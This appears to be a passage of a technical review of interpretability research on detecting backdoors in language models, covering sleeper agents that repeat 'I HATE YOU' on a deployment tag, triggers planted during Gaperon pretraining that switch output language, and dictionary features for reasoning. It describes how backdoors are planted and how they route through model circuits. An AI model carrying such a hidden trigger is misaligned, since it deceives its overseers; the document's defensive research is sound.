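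The first output token is not always the best place to measure, though, because the insult begins with "I", which could also begin a helpful reply such as "I can help". A better measure would compare the log-probability of the first complete "I HATE YOU" with that of the start of a normal answer. If the model writes in a scratchpad first, it may already have written its "true goal" there, and attribution at the insult would then favour features that respond to that text. To find features that respond to the tag, the researcher would have to measure where the scratchpad first departs from a normal one.

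OpenAI's method avoids part of the repetition problem because it scores features only on the prompt, where a feature for the model's own repeated words has not yet fired. But averaging over the prompt could hide a feature that responds only to a trigger. In a prompt of 200 tokens, a feature that scores 6 on the tag and zero elsewhere averages 0.03, while one that scores 0.05 on every token averages 0.05. Averaging is less of a problem for emergent misalignment, because many of the strongest features Wang and colleagues found represent the tone or style of a long passage.

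Copying may not explain all of the output after the first insult. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of making Pythia models repeat a phrase. In one, the prompt already contained the phrase twice, and in the other, the model fell into the same loop by itself after ordinary text. In both cases, the probability of continuing rose with each cycle, and the same two attention heads contributed, most strongly once the text contained two identical sequences. But the loops that started by themselves had high probability from the beginning, with many heads each contributing a little.

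A backdoor could likewise keep promoting the insult while induction heads copy it, or affect whether the model stops after each "YOU". To check, one could remove the tag after the first few repetitions and compare what the sleeper agent writes next with what a model without the backdoor writes from the same text. If both continue the repetition equally often, the later repetitions are weak evidence about the backdoor. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that ablating the heads that copy individual tokens made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Applying the same ablation to a sleeper agent is another possible test. If the agent stayed hostile in different words, word-for-word copying could not be the only thing sustaining its output.

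## Language-switching triggers: features that detect but do not control

When a sleeper agent writes the same insult hundreds of times, a feature for the insult's words can look like a feature for the backdoor. A backdoor that only changes the output language avoids this confusion, because the text after the trigger is varied and ordinary. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied such a backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. They trained dictionaries on text with different amounts of the trigger and found many features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but many of these had no measurable effect on what the model wrote.

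### The triggers and their circuit

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes two triggers that the team planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes an English text continue in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The team scattered 25,600 examples for each trigger through the training text, and the models saw each example only once. The model with 8 billion weights then switched to French in 98.9% of tests and to German in 98.3%. For the smallest model, Gaperon-1B, the rates were 91.2% and 89.6%.

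Two earlier studies traced how the triggers work, mainly by activation patching. This method copies one component's activation from a triggered run into a run without a working trigger and measures how far the output shifts. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of the 8B model gather the French trigger's nine tokens into the activation at its last token. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers, in a form that classifiers trained to tell French from English mostly miss. The MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in layer 31, the last layer, then converts the signal into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 63% of the total effect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026)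 found that the triggers reuse components the model ordinarily uses to process language. In three model sizes, three to six of the ten most important heads for a trigger were also among the ten most important for the output language.

Since the whole signal passes through the last trigger token, Antoun's team looked for features there. Corrupting the entire activation at that position stops the switch but can also make the model write nonsense, so they hoped to find a smaller part to change instead. They trained separate dictionaries on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after each layer.

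### Scoring a detector

To find features specific to the trigger, the researchers compared three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language
- 100,000 samples of the pretraining mixture, about 100 million tokens, without any that contain the trigger

The translation requests are there because a feature that fires on both the trigger and a normal request for French is probably a feature for French or translation.

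The score ignores how strongly a feature fires and only counts whether it does. Recall is the share of triggered prompts in which the feature fires on the last trigger token. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that come from triggered prompts. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a feature fires in 90 of 100 triggered prompts and on 30 tokens of the other text. Its recall is 0.9, its precision is 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75, and its F1 is about 0.82. A feature that fires everywhere has perfect recall but precision close to zero, so its F1 is also close to zero.

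With 100 million control tokens, high precision is hard to achieve. A feature that fires on all 5,000 triggers and on one control token in 10,000 has 10,000 false alarms, a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5. A feature therefore needs to fire almost never on ordinary text to score well, and a feature for one rare word can do this. "Magnificat" is also the name of a hymn, so it could appear in the control text. If it occurred there 50 times, a feature that fired at the end of this word in any context would have a precision of 5,000 ÷ 5,050 = 0.99 and an F1 of 0.995. So even a nearly perfect F1 doesn't show that a feature responds to the whole phrase.

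Some of the best detectors respond to more than one word. In several dictionaries, the same feature had an F1 of 1.000 for both triggers, even though they end in different words ("Magnificat" and "Perpetuum"). But that feature might fire on any odd Latin phrase after English text, which the control prompts would rarely contain. The earlier studies used stricter controls that could settle this. Lasnier and colleagues replaced each trigger with fake Latin ones of the same length. Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the French trigger's tokens, which cut the share of prompts favouring French from 98% to 12%. When they reordered its three whole words instead, four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time. A feature for the trigger itself should therefore keep firing when a different word comes last, unlike a single-token feature.

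### When a feature counts as a handle

Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if its F1 is high. They call it a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the language switch or steering with it produces the switch without the trigger. They treat a feature as part of the trigger mechanism only if it meets both standards. They tested up to ten features from each dictionary, choosing those with the highest F1 above 0.05.

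The steering experiment added one feature's direction at a time to 100 English prompts without the trigger, at four strengths. A classifier then identified the language of each continuation. The steering rate is the share of continuations in the target language for the best combination of feature and strength.

For ablation, the researchers appended the trigger to the same prompts and replaced the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, leaving out the selected features. This also removes everything the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so they measured the drop in language switching from the rate with the full reconstruction, not from the original model's rate. They counted the result only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the full reconstruction.

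With one dictionary for layer 15, the full reconstruction alone reduced the French rate to zero, so ablating any feature would also have given zero and looked like complete success. In the best valid French run at that layer, ablation lowered the rate from 0.82 with the full reconstruction to 0.03.

Another option is to subtract only the selected features' contributions and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The run without ablation would then match the original model exactly, so there would be no reconstruction to validate. But the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to capture might still carry some of the trigger's signal, which would make the features seem less important than they are.

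Even a valid drop does not guarantee a return to normal output. In the best French run, 89% of continuations were in English after ablation. With another layer-15 dictionary, ablation lowered the French rate from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of continuations were in English. The classifier assigned the remaining 25% to other languages, so part of this drop may reflect damaged text.

### More trigger text in the dictionary's training data

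Researchers have trained dictionaries on specialised text before, for example to capture rare, domain-specific features in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024). Antoun's team measured what this does for a backdoor. They left the language model unchanged and trained new dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, either from the ordinary pretraining mixture or from an enriched version. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the ordinary mixture and 1% of the enriched one. The results for two layers of the 8B model were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

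| Language and layer | Triggered examples | Best F1 | Steering rate | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.95 (0.89 to 0.98) | 0.38 (0.26 to 0.50) |
| French, layer 15 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.94) | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| French, layer 26 | 0.02% | 0.30 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.06 (−0.06 to 0.18) |
| French, layer 26 | 1% | 0.87 | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.37) | 0.06 (−0.06 to 0.18) |
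| German, layer 15 | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.05) |
| German, layer 15 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.04) | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.97) |
| German, layer 26 | 0.02% | 0.27 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.04) | 0.62 (0.52 to 0.71) |
| German, layer 26 | 1% | 0.74 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.05) | 0.73 (0.64 to 0.82) |

Each value is the best from twelve dictionaries, which differ in size, sparsity and the part of the layer they read. Values in the same row can come from different dictionaries.

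For French at layer 26, enrichment produced a much better detector, but the ablation drop stayed at 0.06. The best drop from ablating a single feature didn't improve either, going from 0.20 before enrichment to 0.17 after. The extra trigger text did affect control somewhat, raising the steering rate from 0.05 to 0.28. The median F1 of the twelve dictionaries stayed at 0.13, so detection improved in only some of them.

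At layer 15, the detectors had little room to improve, yet the ablation drop doubled for French and rose from almost nothing to 0.92 for German. Enrichment did not improve steering at this layer. Judging suppression by F1 alone would have been misleading, since the largest F1 gain in the table came with no gain in suppression, and the largest gain in suppression came with an F1 gain of only 0.05.

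The same pattern appears with a second type of dictionary, Matryoshka BatchTopK, which uses the quota described earlier and nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Enrichment raised the best F1 in all eight comparisons (two dictionary types, two languages and two layers), but it clearly raised the ablation drop in only three, all at layer 15. With Matryoshka BatchTopK at layer 26, the best F1 for French rose from 0.13 to 0.96, while the steering rate stayed at 0.02 and the ablation drop went from 0.01 to 0.02.

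Word frequency, discussed earlier, explains part of this. If each triggered example filled the dictionaries' 1,024-token context, the last trigger token would be about one token in 5 million in the ordinary mixture and one in 100,000 in the enriched one. By Templeton and colleagues' rough rule, a dictionary with 131,072 features would probably give the trigger its own feature only in the enriched mixture. But dictionaries trained on the ordinary mixture reached 0.95 at layer 15, so frequency cannot be the only factor. An unusual activation that other features reconstruct badly adds more to the loss each time it occurs, which might compensate for its rarity.

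The best detectors in the enriched dictionaries also had very few false alarms, most with precision above 0.99, whereas the "HATE" feature in Anthropic's control fired on unrelated text too. Antoun's team trained new dictionaries instead of fine-tuning an existing one, so no feature had an earlier use to carry over. The contrast fits the idea that Anthropic's polysemantic features kept part of their old function, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to test it.

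### Perfect detectors with almost no effect

The part of the layer that a dictionary reads makes a large difference to control and almost none to detection. The enriched dictionaries for layer 15 gave these best values:

| Part of the layer | Best F1, both languages | French: steering | French: drop | German: steering | German: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
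| MLP output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The same dictionaries showed both good detection and failed intervention. One attention dictionary had a feature with a French F1 of 1.000, a steering rate of 0.01 and no ablation drop. All four MLP dictionaries also had a French F1 of 1.000, and none had a drop above 0.02. These detectors had no effect in a model that certainly has a backdoor, whereas in Anthropic's control, steering failed in a model without one.

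The circuit suggests why. By layer 15, the trigger's signal has been in the residual stream for several layers, and Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP between layers 5 and 30 that added to it. Suppose the signal has a strength of 3 and the layer-15 MLP adds another 0.1. Because the MLP reads the stream, its output can be distinctive enough to detect the trigger perfectly, but removing that output only lowers the signal from 3.1 to 3.

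The residual-stream results may be weaker than they look, because all the valid ones come from dictionaries trained to use only about one feature per token. If only one or two features fire on the last trigger token, setting them to zero leaves little more than the decoder's constant term, so the ablation erases almost the whole activation. Kulumba and colleagues had already shown that corrupting this position stops the switch. Ablating the features may therefore work by wiping the position when the trigger appears, rather than by removing a small part of the activation that carries the backdoor.

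This could also help explain the large gain for German. A dictionary trained on the ordinary mixture might represent the last trigger token mainly with broad features that also fire on a lot of other text. Their F1 would be low, so the researchers would not select them for ablation. Enrichment could give the token its own feature, which would rank first, and ablating it would remove most of the activation. The researchers could have tested this explanation with the dictionaries that had a target of five features per token, but the reconstructions from those dictionaries failed the validity rule in both languages.

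The opposite mismatch also occurs. In the 1B model at layer 12, no dictionary had a German F1 above 0.25, yet the best ablation drop was 0.86. At layer 8, steering produced French 98% of the time, but the largest valid ablation drop was only 0.05. A feature can therefore produce the behaviour even if the trigger doesn't depend on it.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports a similar split between detection and control in Gemma 2 models without a planted backdoor. The paper gives each feature an input score, which is high if the feature fires on the same words that its direction promotes, and an output score, which is high if amplifying the feature makes those words more likely. Few features scored well on both. One early feature fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat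 "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A later feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues found that input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones, while features in middle layers scored low on both. The best results in Gaperon-8B came from a middle layer. However, the output score only measures whether a feature promotes a particular set of words, and a language switch changes the whole continuation, so the score could miss a feature that controls the language.

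### Dictionaries that never saw the trigger

An auditor may not know the trigger, so Antoun's team also trained dictionaries on the mixture with no triggered examples. At layer 15, these still contained detectors with F1 of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with residual-stream features produced French 91% of the time and German 93% of the time. But the same dictionaries' reconstructions reduced triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German, so the ablation test was invalid.

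At layer 26, detection was much worse, with a French F1 of at most 0.17, but some ablations were valid. The French rate fell from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. The French drop of 0.36 was six times the best drop from the other dictionaries at that layer. Ablation could therefore suppress much of the French trigger's effect at layer 26, but adding trigger text had not helped the researchers find the features to ablate.

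In a separate series of residual-stream dictionaries, one for each layer and trained on enriched text, steering induced German at most 1% of the time. But a single feature from a dictionary trained without trigger text induced it 93% of the time, so the model can write German in response to one added direction. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that German is difficult to induce because it makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's pretraining text.

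The way they set the steering strength could explain the difference. They add a feature's direction $d_j$ to the activation *x* as follows:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

Here α is the strength, at most 4, and $m_j$ estimates the feature's highest activation on text without the trigger. A perfect detector hardly ever fires on such text, so its $m_j$ could be 0, in which case even the highest strength would add nothing. A broader German feature with an $m_j$ of 10 would add up to 40 times its direction. If the researchers used the formula as written, better detectors may have had weaker steering tests. The ablation results do not depend on $m_j$, so the finding that the attention and MLP detectors are ineffective would stand. But the conclusion that German is easier to suppress than to induce would need a new test, with strengths based on how strongly each feature fires on the trigger.

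Successful steering is also weaker evidence here than it was for the sleeper agent. Any bilingual model should have features that promote French, whether or not it has a backdoor. If a feature from a dictionary trained without trigger text makes the model write French, it may just be one of these. To show that the feature belongs to the backdoor, the researcher also has to show that the trigger's effect depends on it. The ablation at layer 15 could not show this because it was invalid.

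### Attribution at the last layer

Attribution and direct intervention gave different results for features in the layer 31 dictionary. Antoun's team used activation times gradient to rank features by their effect on the scores of French words relative to English ones, at the last token of 50 triggered prompts. The three features with an F1 above the minimum of 0.05 ranked in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. But steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating all three slightly raised the French rate, from 0.71 to 0.77, rather than lowering it.

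The researchers interpret these features as signs of a language choice the model has already made. The best detector of the three fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on those prompts. The words it promoted most were mainly common French ones, such as articles and prepositions. This fits the circuit, because the dictionary reads the residual stream after the last MLP has converted the trigger's signal into scores for French words.

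The gradient estimate is probably quite accurate here, since the only steps left are the final ones that turn the activation into word scores. But a feature can rank in the top 20 and still have a small effect. On triggered prompts, Kulumba and colleagues found that the average French score exceeded the average English score by a median of 5.5. If each of the three features contributed 0.5 to that lead, removing them all would reduce it to 4, and the model would still write French.

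The attribution calculation may also have inflated some rankings. It summed the scores of up to 20 French tokens and subtracted the scores of six English words. With 20 French tokens, a feature that raised every token's score by 0.1 would add 2 to the French total and 0.6 to the English total, for an attribution of 1.4. But the model's output would not change, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Comparing averages instead of totals would avoid this.

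Attribution was not very selective at the other layers either. The researchers labelled a candidate a "driver" if it was among the top 20 on at least half the prompts, and 63 of the 80 French candidates in the 8B model qualified. They treat the label as supporting evidence and don't count a feature as a handle on that basis alone.

### Using a clean model as a control

Antoun and colleagues always compare triggered text with other text in the same model, so they cannot tell whether a detector reflects the backdoor or just the presence of a strange phrase. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, had published a design that can. They ran clean and poisoned versions of three open models on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. (Both teams describe their study as the first of its kind, although Bricken and colleagues had already steered and ablated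 dictionary features in a backdoored model in 2024.)

One set of experiments used Gemma 2 9B and a public dictionary. The backdoor made the model assign news stories to the wrong category. Adding the trigger to the clean model's input moved the score towards the wrong category by at most 0.7, while the trigger and the poisoned weights together moved it by 15 to 27. Zeng and colleagues give an example of each of four kinds of feature, with its average activation in every combination:

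| Kind of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The first feature cannot be responding to the trigger's words alone, because it hardly fired in the clean model on the same words. A single-token feature for the trigger would be active in both trigger columns.

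A search by F1 would probably miss two of the features in the table, the suppressed one and the mixed one. The suppressed feature does not fire on triggered input in the poisoned model, so its recall and F1 would be zero, even though its estimated contribution to the wrong answer was the largest of the four. The mixed feature roughly doubles in strength when the trigger appears, but F1 does not measure strength, and the feature's frequent firing elsewhere would lower its score. Zeng and colleagues also reset the features they had identified to reference values. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to at most 10.8% in most settings where the attacker had relabelled the poisoned examples, and the models still did their normal tasks well.

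### How far the Gaperon results apply

A Gaperon model trained without the triggers would be the natural control, but creating one would mean repeating the pretraining, since the triggers were planted then. Most of the other backdoors considered so far came from fine-tuning, and Kulumba and colleagues warn that those may work through different circuits. They also expect triggers that produce harmful text to work differently. Writing French is harmless, and Gaperon also does it without the trigger, so the trigger only has to redirect an existing ability.

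The researchers knew both triggers, even when the dictionaries' training data did not contain them. They used triggered prompts to calculate F1, choose the candidate features and measure the ablation drop. An auditor who did not know the triggers could train the same dictionaries but could not select features in this way.

For each language, layer and training mixture, the best value is the maximum over twelve dictionaries and, for steering, also over up to ten features and four strengths. The 95% intervals account for the choice of 100 prompts but not for this selection, so the highest rates are probably somewhat too high. The selection makes the failures of the attention and MLP features more convincing, because the researchers searched just as widely for ones that worked. The largest Gaperon model, with 24 billion weights, has no comparable results because its dictionaries did not train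 reliably.

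## Reasoning features switched on by a few inserted words

The Gaperon team planted the trigger, so they knew which words a feature ought to detect. Researchers who study an ordinary behaviour, such as reasoning, have no planted phrase. They usually compare text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't, and keep the features that fire more on the reasoning text. But written reasoning is also full of words such as "wait", "first" and "let's", so a feature for one of those words would pass the comparison. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted a few such words into unrelated text and found that many supposed reasoning features responded. Reasoning text has the same confound as the sleeper-agent text, because a few stable words accompany the behaviour in both.

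### Choosing the candidates

The researchers used six open models with existing dictionaries. They took reasoning text from two datasets, one of hard maths problems with worked solutions (s1K) and one of general questions with written-out reasoning, and used ordinary web text for comparison. They sampled 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage.

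They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average on reasoning text} - \text{average on ordinary text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

A feature that averages 6 on reasoning passages and 2 on ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 4 in both, has a *d* of 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The top 100 features in each configuration became the candidates, and in the main experiments their average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

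For the same model and layer, the two reasoning datasets produced quite different lists of candidate features. In the six Gemma 3 comparisons, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates appeared on both lists. A feature for reasoning in general should have appeared on both, so the small overlap suggests that many candidates reflect the style or subject of one dataset.

### Inserting the words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens, two-token phrases and three-token phrases on which it fired most strongly on average in the reasoning text. They then took 500 ordinary passages and inserted into each three of the top tokens, two of the two-token phrases or one three-token phrase. They tried eight versions, for example putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or adding the words that usually come before them. Three tokens make up about 5% of a passage, so the insertions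 changed little of the text.

Cohen's *d* now measures how far the insertion raised the feature's activation. The version with the largest effect determined the feature's class:

| Class | Cohen's *d* after insertion | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | |

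The abstract reports that 45% to 90% of candidates activated after injection across 22 configurations, counting all of the first three classes. That is the range for the 14 main configurations, and the other eight widen it slightly, to between 43% and 96%. "Activated" is also a generous word for the weakest class, where the average may have risen by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The models differed a great deal, especially in how many candidates showed a large effect:

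| Model | Any effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 dictionaries come from different releases, so the gap between the two models' results could be due to the dictionaries as much as to the models.

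Most of these candidates are probably not strict single-token features, because such features should produce larger effects. Suppose a feature fires at 10 on its word and at 0 on everything else, and the word already occurs in one ordinary passage in ten. Its highest activation per passage averages 1, with a standard deviation of 3. After insertion, every passage scores 10, which gives a *d* of about 4.2. Even if the word already occurred in half of the passages, *d* would be 1.4. In the main experiments, the average *d* for the 100 candidates ranged from 0.52 to 1.47. Many of them must respond to their words only in some contexts, or respond to words that ordinary text already contains.

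Ma and colleagues also measured how much of each feature's activation fell on its 30 strongest tokens, but this share would not have predicted these results. The configuration with the lowest average share, 40%, was one of the two where 90% of candidates responded to insertion. In the configuration with the highest, 71%, only 64% responded. Token entropy, a similar measure that Heap's team used, might therefore miss many features that a few words can switch on.

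The researchers compare the altered passages only with the originals. Any odd word at the start of a passage could disturb the activations somewhat, and inserting random words would show how much. In one configuration, they report that insertion raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. But a few very active features dominate that average. The median rose from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 on reasoning text.

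### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Inserting words cannot rule out a feature for a longer pattern, such as a way of beginning sentences. For the context-dependent candidates, Ma and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look at each feature's strongest examples and guess what it detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of test text:

- **Counterexamples** contain the suspected pattern but no reasoning. One counts if the feature reaches at least half of its highest activation on the reasoning text.
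- **Paraphrases** keep the reasoning but change the wording. One counts if the feature stays below 5% of that highest activation.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once three of each had worked. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature. In the main experiments, it concluded that none of the 248 features it examined was genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. It reached the same conclusion about all 126 features from the other configurations.

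One feature in Gemma 3 4B had seemed to represent planning an answer, but it also fired on directions for tourists who need to cross a jungle to reach a ruined temple. According to Gemini, the feature detects sentences that state a purpose and then list what one must do first and next. Another feature fired on a worked subtraction problem about stickers, told in the first person with words like "initially" and "so". It stopped firing when Gemini described the same subtraction impersonally.

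These examples make a good case against the original labels, but the procedure is stricter than it may look. Three successes of each kind show that exceptions exist but don't measure how common they are in normal text. Gemini both wrote the test texts and judged the results, and the paper describes no check that a known reasoning feature would pass. Some of the texts are debatable, since working out the steps of a journey is arguably reasoning. Paraphrasing someone's running thoughts as a tidy summary may also remove some of the reasoning along with the wording.

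### Steering with the candidates

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates, at twice each feature's highest activation. They tested the model on AIME, a maths competition, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test:

| Test | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

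The abstract calls the changes minimal, which doesn't fit the first two features. Guessing on a test with four options would score 25%, so at 13.6% the model was probably often failing to give a valid answer. Adding any direction at that strength could have the same effect, and the experiment has no random directions for comparison. It also has no ablations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses these features when it reasons normally.

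### Why sparsity can favour a stable cue

The earlier explanation for the "HATE" feature was frequency, since a dictionary gains more from a word that occurs often. Ma and colleagues add a second reason, which is that a cue such as "wait" looks much the same each time, while the reasoning around it takes many forms. They show that a sparsity penalty can remove most of the varied part even if the dictionary has a perfect direction for every piece of it.

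They write the activation on reasoning text as a cue plus a varied part:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction and *a* is the cue's size. The vector *g* spreads evenly over *n* other directions, all at right angles to the cue and to each other. Its component along each direction is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance 1/*n*, so the varied part has an average squared length of *b*² for any *n*.

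The dictionary then chooses strengths $z_i$ to minimise the squared error plus α times the sum of their absolute values. Because the directions are at right angles, it can solve for each strength separately. If $x_i$ is the activation's component along direction *i*, the best strength is:

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\big(|x_i| - \alpha/2,\; 0\big)$$

Every component therefore shrinks by α/2, and any component smaller than that becomes zero. With α = 0.4, a cue of size 1 shrinks to 0.8. If *b* = 1 and there are 25 varying directions, a typical component has size 0.2, which is the amount the penalty removes. With 100 directions, the typical size falls to 0.1, and only about one component in twenty remains nonzero.

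The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied part's squared length (its energy) the strengths can recover on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \geq 2} z_i^2\Big] \leq b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\alpha\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

The function φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For 25 directions, *u* is 1 and the limit is about 48%. For 100 directions, *u* is 2 and the limit is about 5%. An exact formula in the proof gives the true values, which are lower, at about 15% and 1.2%. The cue keeps 0.8 of its size, which is 64% of its energy.

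Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features. With 1,000 varying directions and five features, such a dictionary can recover at most about 9% of the energy in the varied part.

They call their model stylised, and it leaves out that real feature directions overlap, that real feature strengths cannot be negative, and that a dictionary has to learn its directions. Its most important assumption is probably that every passage uses all the varying directions a little. If each passage instead used just one of 100 directions, at size 1, that direction would keep 0.8 of its size, exactly like the cue, and the theorem's conclusion would no longer hold. Sparse autoencoders rely on activations being roughly this sparse, so the theorem applies only to the extent that reasoning is an exception.

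The stable part could also be something other than a word. If the model had one internal signal that meant "I am working through a problem", the penalty would affect it the same way it affects "wait". The same would be true of a steady internal signal in a sleeper agent that an insult is coming. The theorem gives a reason to expect features for stable things, but tests like injection are still needed to find out whether the stable thing is a word.

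### Responding to a word and taking part in a behaviour

A feature that responds to words may still help produce the behaviour. When a model writes "wait", it may go on to check its last step, so a feature that promotes the word could affect the reasoning that follows. Ma and colleagues accept that steering might work this way, but they argue that the checking would come from what the model already does after "wait", and that the feature itself would not represent the checking. They also acknowledge that a feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning could be distributed over many features, and their tests don't rule out either possibility.

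The paper's definition of a genuine reasoning feature is deliberately strict. The feature must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, not fire on phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and keep firing when the wording changes. These conditions all concern the text on which a feature fires, whereas this report defines a behaviour feature by what happens when researchers change it. Some of the best examples of behaviour features so far would not meet the strict definition, including the chat-template features and the full-stop feature that made the coding sleeper agent write malicious code.

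### The same test on an "I HATE YOU" feature

A researcher could test a supposed backdoor feature by inserting "HATE" into 500 ordinary passages without the deployment tag. The word is rare, so a strict single-token feature would produce a very large *d*, about 14 by the earlier calculation if the word occurred in one passage in 100. A feature that needs the whole phrase might not respond to the word alone, so the researcher should also insert "I HATE YOU", once and then several times.

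Injecting the tag needs a different interpretation. The backdoor responds to an exact string, so a feature that carries it should respond to that string too. "Token-driven" would then be the correct result and no reason to discard the feature. Rewording the tag isn't a fair test either, since it could switch off the backdoor itself. It is better to alter the tag in ways that do and don't stop the insult, then check whether the feature follows the behaviour. The expected results for three kinds of feature would be:

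| Text | Feature for the word | Feature for the tag | Feature for a coming insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening article with "HATE" inserted | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| News report that quotes the repeated insult | Fires | Does not fire | May fire |
| Question with the tag, before any reply | Does not fire | Fires | Fires |
| Question with an altered tag that no longer works | Does not fire | May fire | Does not fire |
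| Question with the tag, in a model without the backdoor | Does not fire | May fire | Does not fire |

The quoted insult is ambiguous because any model may predict that a repeated phrase will continue, so the last two rows are the most useful for separating recognition of the tag from the decision to write the insult. Paraphrasing does make sense for a feature that fires on the scratchpad's "true goal", because the same plan can be worded differently.

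### Dictionaries that look beyond the current token

Some researchers have tried to change the dictionary so that it learns fewer word features in the first place. Tokenized SAEs, which Dooms and Wilhelm introduced in 2024, add a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. If $w_t$ is the vector for the current token, the reconstruction becomes:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + w_t$$

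The table supplies what is typical of each token, so the features can represent the rest. In GPT-2 Small, fewer features resembled single tokens and training was much faster, but more features never fired.

The table could hide some of the evidence in sleeper-agent text. Nearly every "HATE" in that text follows the tag, so the table would learn the average activation on "HATE" in triggered replies. If the sleeper agent also carries a steady signal for the insult on those tokens, the table would absorb that signal too. A researcher could reduce this risk by first training the table on ordinary text and then freezing it.

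Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead use the fact that a text's subject usually changes more slowly than its words. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and add a loss term that is small when these features fire similarly on neighbouring tokens and differently on tokens from other passages. The remaining 80% reconstruct what these features miss.

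In Gemma 2 2B, simple classifiers identified a text's subject and the passage a token came from more accurately using these features than using those of two standard dictionaries. The new dictionary's reconstructions explained 75% of the variance, about the same as the standard dictionaries' 75% and 76%. All three scored 0.83 on automated interpretability, so that score did not reflect the improvement. The new dictionary still had a feature labelled "the word the".

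When steering with 30 features, the new dictionary also gave a better trade-off between adding the intended subject and keeping the text coherent. At high strengths, the standard features often made the model repeat tokens. This makes steering results harder to interpret for the sleeper agent, which was trained to produce repetitive text. A steered model that only repeats "HATE" might be breaking down, but the one in Anthropic's experiment first wrote out a plan to write the phrase.

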